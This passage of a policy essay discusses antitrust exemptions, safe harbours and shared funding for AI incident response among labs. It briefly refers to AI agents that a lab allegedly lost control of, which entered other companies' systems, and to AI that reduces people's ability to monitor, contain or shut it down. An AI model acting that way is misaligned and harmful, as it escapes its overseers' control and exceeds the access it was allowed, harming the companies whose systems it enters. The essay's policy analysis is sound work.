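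AI companies disagree about how serious the legal problem is. OpenAI's policy chief said the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety with Anthropic and Google, while Anthropic's chief executive had called for permission to coordinate a slower pace of development (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Agreeing to slow development is much riskier under competition law than sharing an incident report, so both companies could be right about their own proposals.

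Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill in July 2026 that would settle much of the uncertainty. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt companies from competition law when they exchange information or assistance to deal with certain AI risks. "Assistance" includes staff, software, hardware and data, so a lab could lend engineers to a rival. The covered risks include AI that substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, contain or shut it down, which seems to describe the OpenAI break-in well. A triage failure at one hospital would probably not qualify, because the clause on critical infrastructure applies only when a significant effect on security, or on national public health or safety, is likely.

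The bill's conditions are fairly strict. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of its action served any other purpose. A company receiving help would need internal controls to stop staff from using that help for other purposes. Labs that agreed to delay or limit a model would have to notify the Justice Department in writing first, but labs that only shared information or lent staff would not. That distinction is sensible because, in an emergency, a lab may need a rival's help within hours.

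The exemption would remove only one reason for companies to hold back. Victims could still sue a lab for the harm its model caused, and regulators could still investigate. The bill also does not make shared incident files confidential.

Google supports the bill, which its vice president for government affairs says gives the industry "clear rules of the road" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The advocacy group Encode AI makes a better argument for it. Its co-executive director says that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent" (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). Even if current law restricts companies less than they claim, a clear exemption would make that excuse harder to use.

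Officials have been hostile to broader exemptions. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek them while lobbying for regulation. The administration has called the companies' bid "moat-digging", meaning trying to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. These criticisms were mainly about a coordinated slowdown and apply much less to incident help, which would cost customers nothing.

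Most of the competition experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance would be useful. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber asked only about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. If existing law can deal with those agreements, as several of the experts believed, it should also be able to deal with one company lending another an engineer to help with an incident.

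Labs could write a mutual aid agreement now, without waiting for Congress, and ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The reply could take several months, but that would matter little if they asked before an emergency. The letter would give company lawyers something to rely on when an engineer needs an answer the same night, though it would not stop private lawsuits.

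The bill may take longer. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. In September, Claims Journal said Congress had a slim chance of passing any AI proposal before the end of 2026.

### Protecting candour without hiding fault

A safe harbour protects a company from certain legal consequences if the company meets set conditions. One objection is that a company could use it to hide mistakes from the people it has harmed. For example, a patient whose treatment came too late needs to know that the hospital's software failed, and Hugging Face's customers needed to know whether attackers had reached their data.

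A 2005 US law lets hospitals send analyses of medical errors to specialist patient safety organisations, and generally prevents people suing the hospital from obtaining those analyses. People suing can still obtain medical records and other original documents. In 2019 the health department's inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals worked with such an organisation, and nearly all of those found it valuable. This is evidence that legal protection encourages hospitals to take part, but their own opinions are weak evidence that taking part makes patients safer.

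The limits of the legal protection need to be enforced. Some hospitals tried to use the law to withhold records that their states required them to keep. In 2016, the health department issued guidance saying that the protection did not cover such records.

An AI safe harbour could make the same distinction. A lab's logs, model versions and alerts would remain available to courts and regulators, and the lab would still have to notify victims. The safe harbour would protect its engineers' written opinions about the cause and their discussions with responders from other companies. A lab that destroyed logs or failed to warn a victim should lose this protection. Schwarcz and colleagues propose a similar exchange for cyber incidents. They would protect investigators' work whether or not a lawyer had hired them, but require companies to disclose specified evidence and findings.

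Keeping helpers separate from enforcers also makes companies more willing to call, as NASA's reporting scheme for pilots shows. Britain has a similar separation for cyberattacks. Its National Cyber Security Centre helps victims, while the Information Commissioner's Office can fine companies that fail to protect personal data. The two agreed in 2023 that the centre would not share a company's confidential information with the commissioner without the company's consent. The commissioner also agreed to consider reducing fines for companies that had worked with the centre.

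California's lawsuit shows why labs might want this separation. The state is relying partly on what OpenAI allegedly admitted about losing control of its agents, and other labs may conclude that they should admit less or count incidents less carefully. A shared response desk should therefore not belong to an attorney general's office. Even so, if a lab's agents entered a company's systems and the lab refused to warn the company, the desk would have to do so itself. It could tell the company what happened without passing on the engineers' opinions about who was at fault.

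Voluntary arrangements also miss the companies that most want to hide something. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, has called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure", as ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) reports. Compulsory membership would stop a lab from using other companies' experience without offering its own, but a reluctant member could still send in reports too vague to help anybody.

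The payment card industry relies less on a company's own account of an incident. Card networks such as Visa can require a shop that has lost customers' card details to hire an approved forensic investigator, who also reports to the networks. Cloud providers or insurers could put a similar condition in their contracts with AI companies. The investigators would then gain experience across many cases, and a company could not keep an incident entirely to itself. Companies would probably still run a separate inquiry for their lawyers, because the investigator's findings could affect who pays for the damage.

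Compulsory levies would stop companies from leaving others to pay. The standing team in the earlier example cost six labs $3 million a year each. If three labs left, the others would have to pay $6 million each, which might persuade another to leave. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, Congress taxed oil a few cents a barrel to build up a fund for cleaning up spills, including those with no identifiable polluter. Deployers could each pay much less because there are so many of them. About 6,000 American hospitals paying $3,000 a year each could fund a team of the same size.

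A levy would do little to make companies report incidents, because a lab that fears a lawsuit isn't worried about a $3 million fee. It could even discourage reporting if it rose with the number of incidents a company disclosed. Basing the levy on company size and letting members call the team at no extra charge would avoid giving companies another reason to stay silent.
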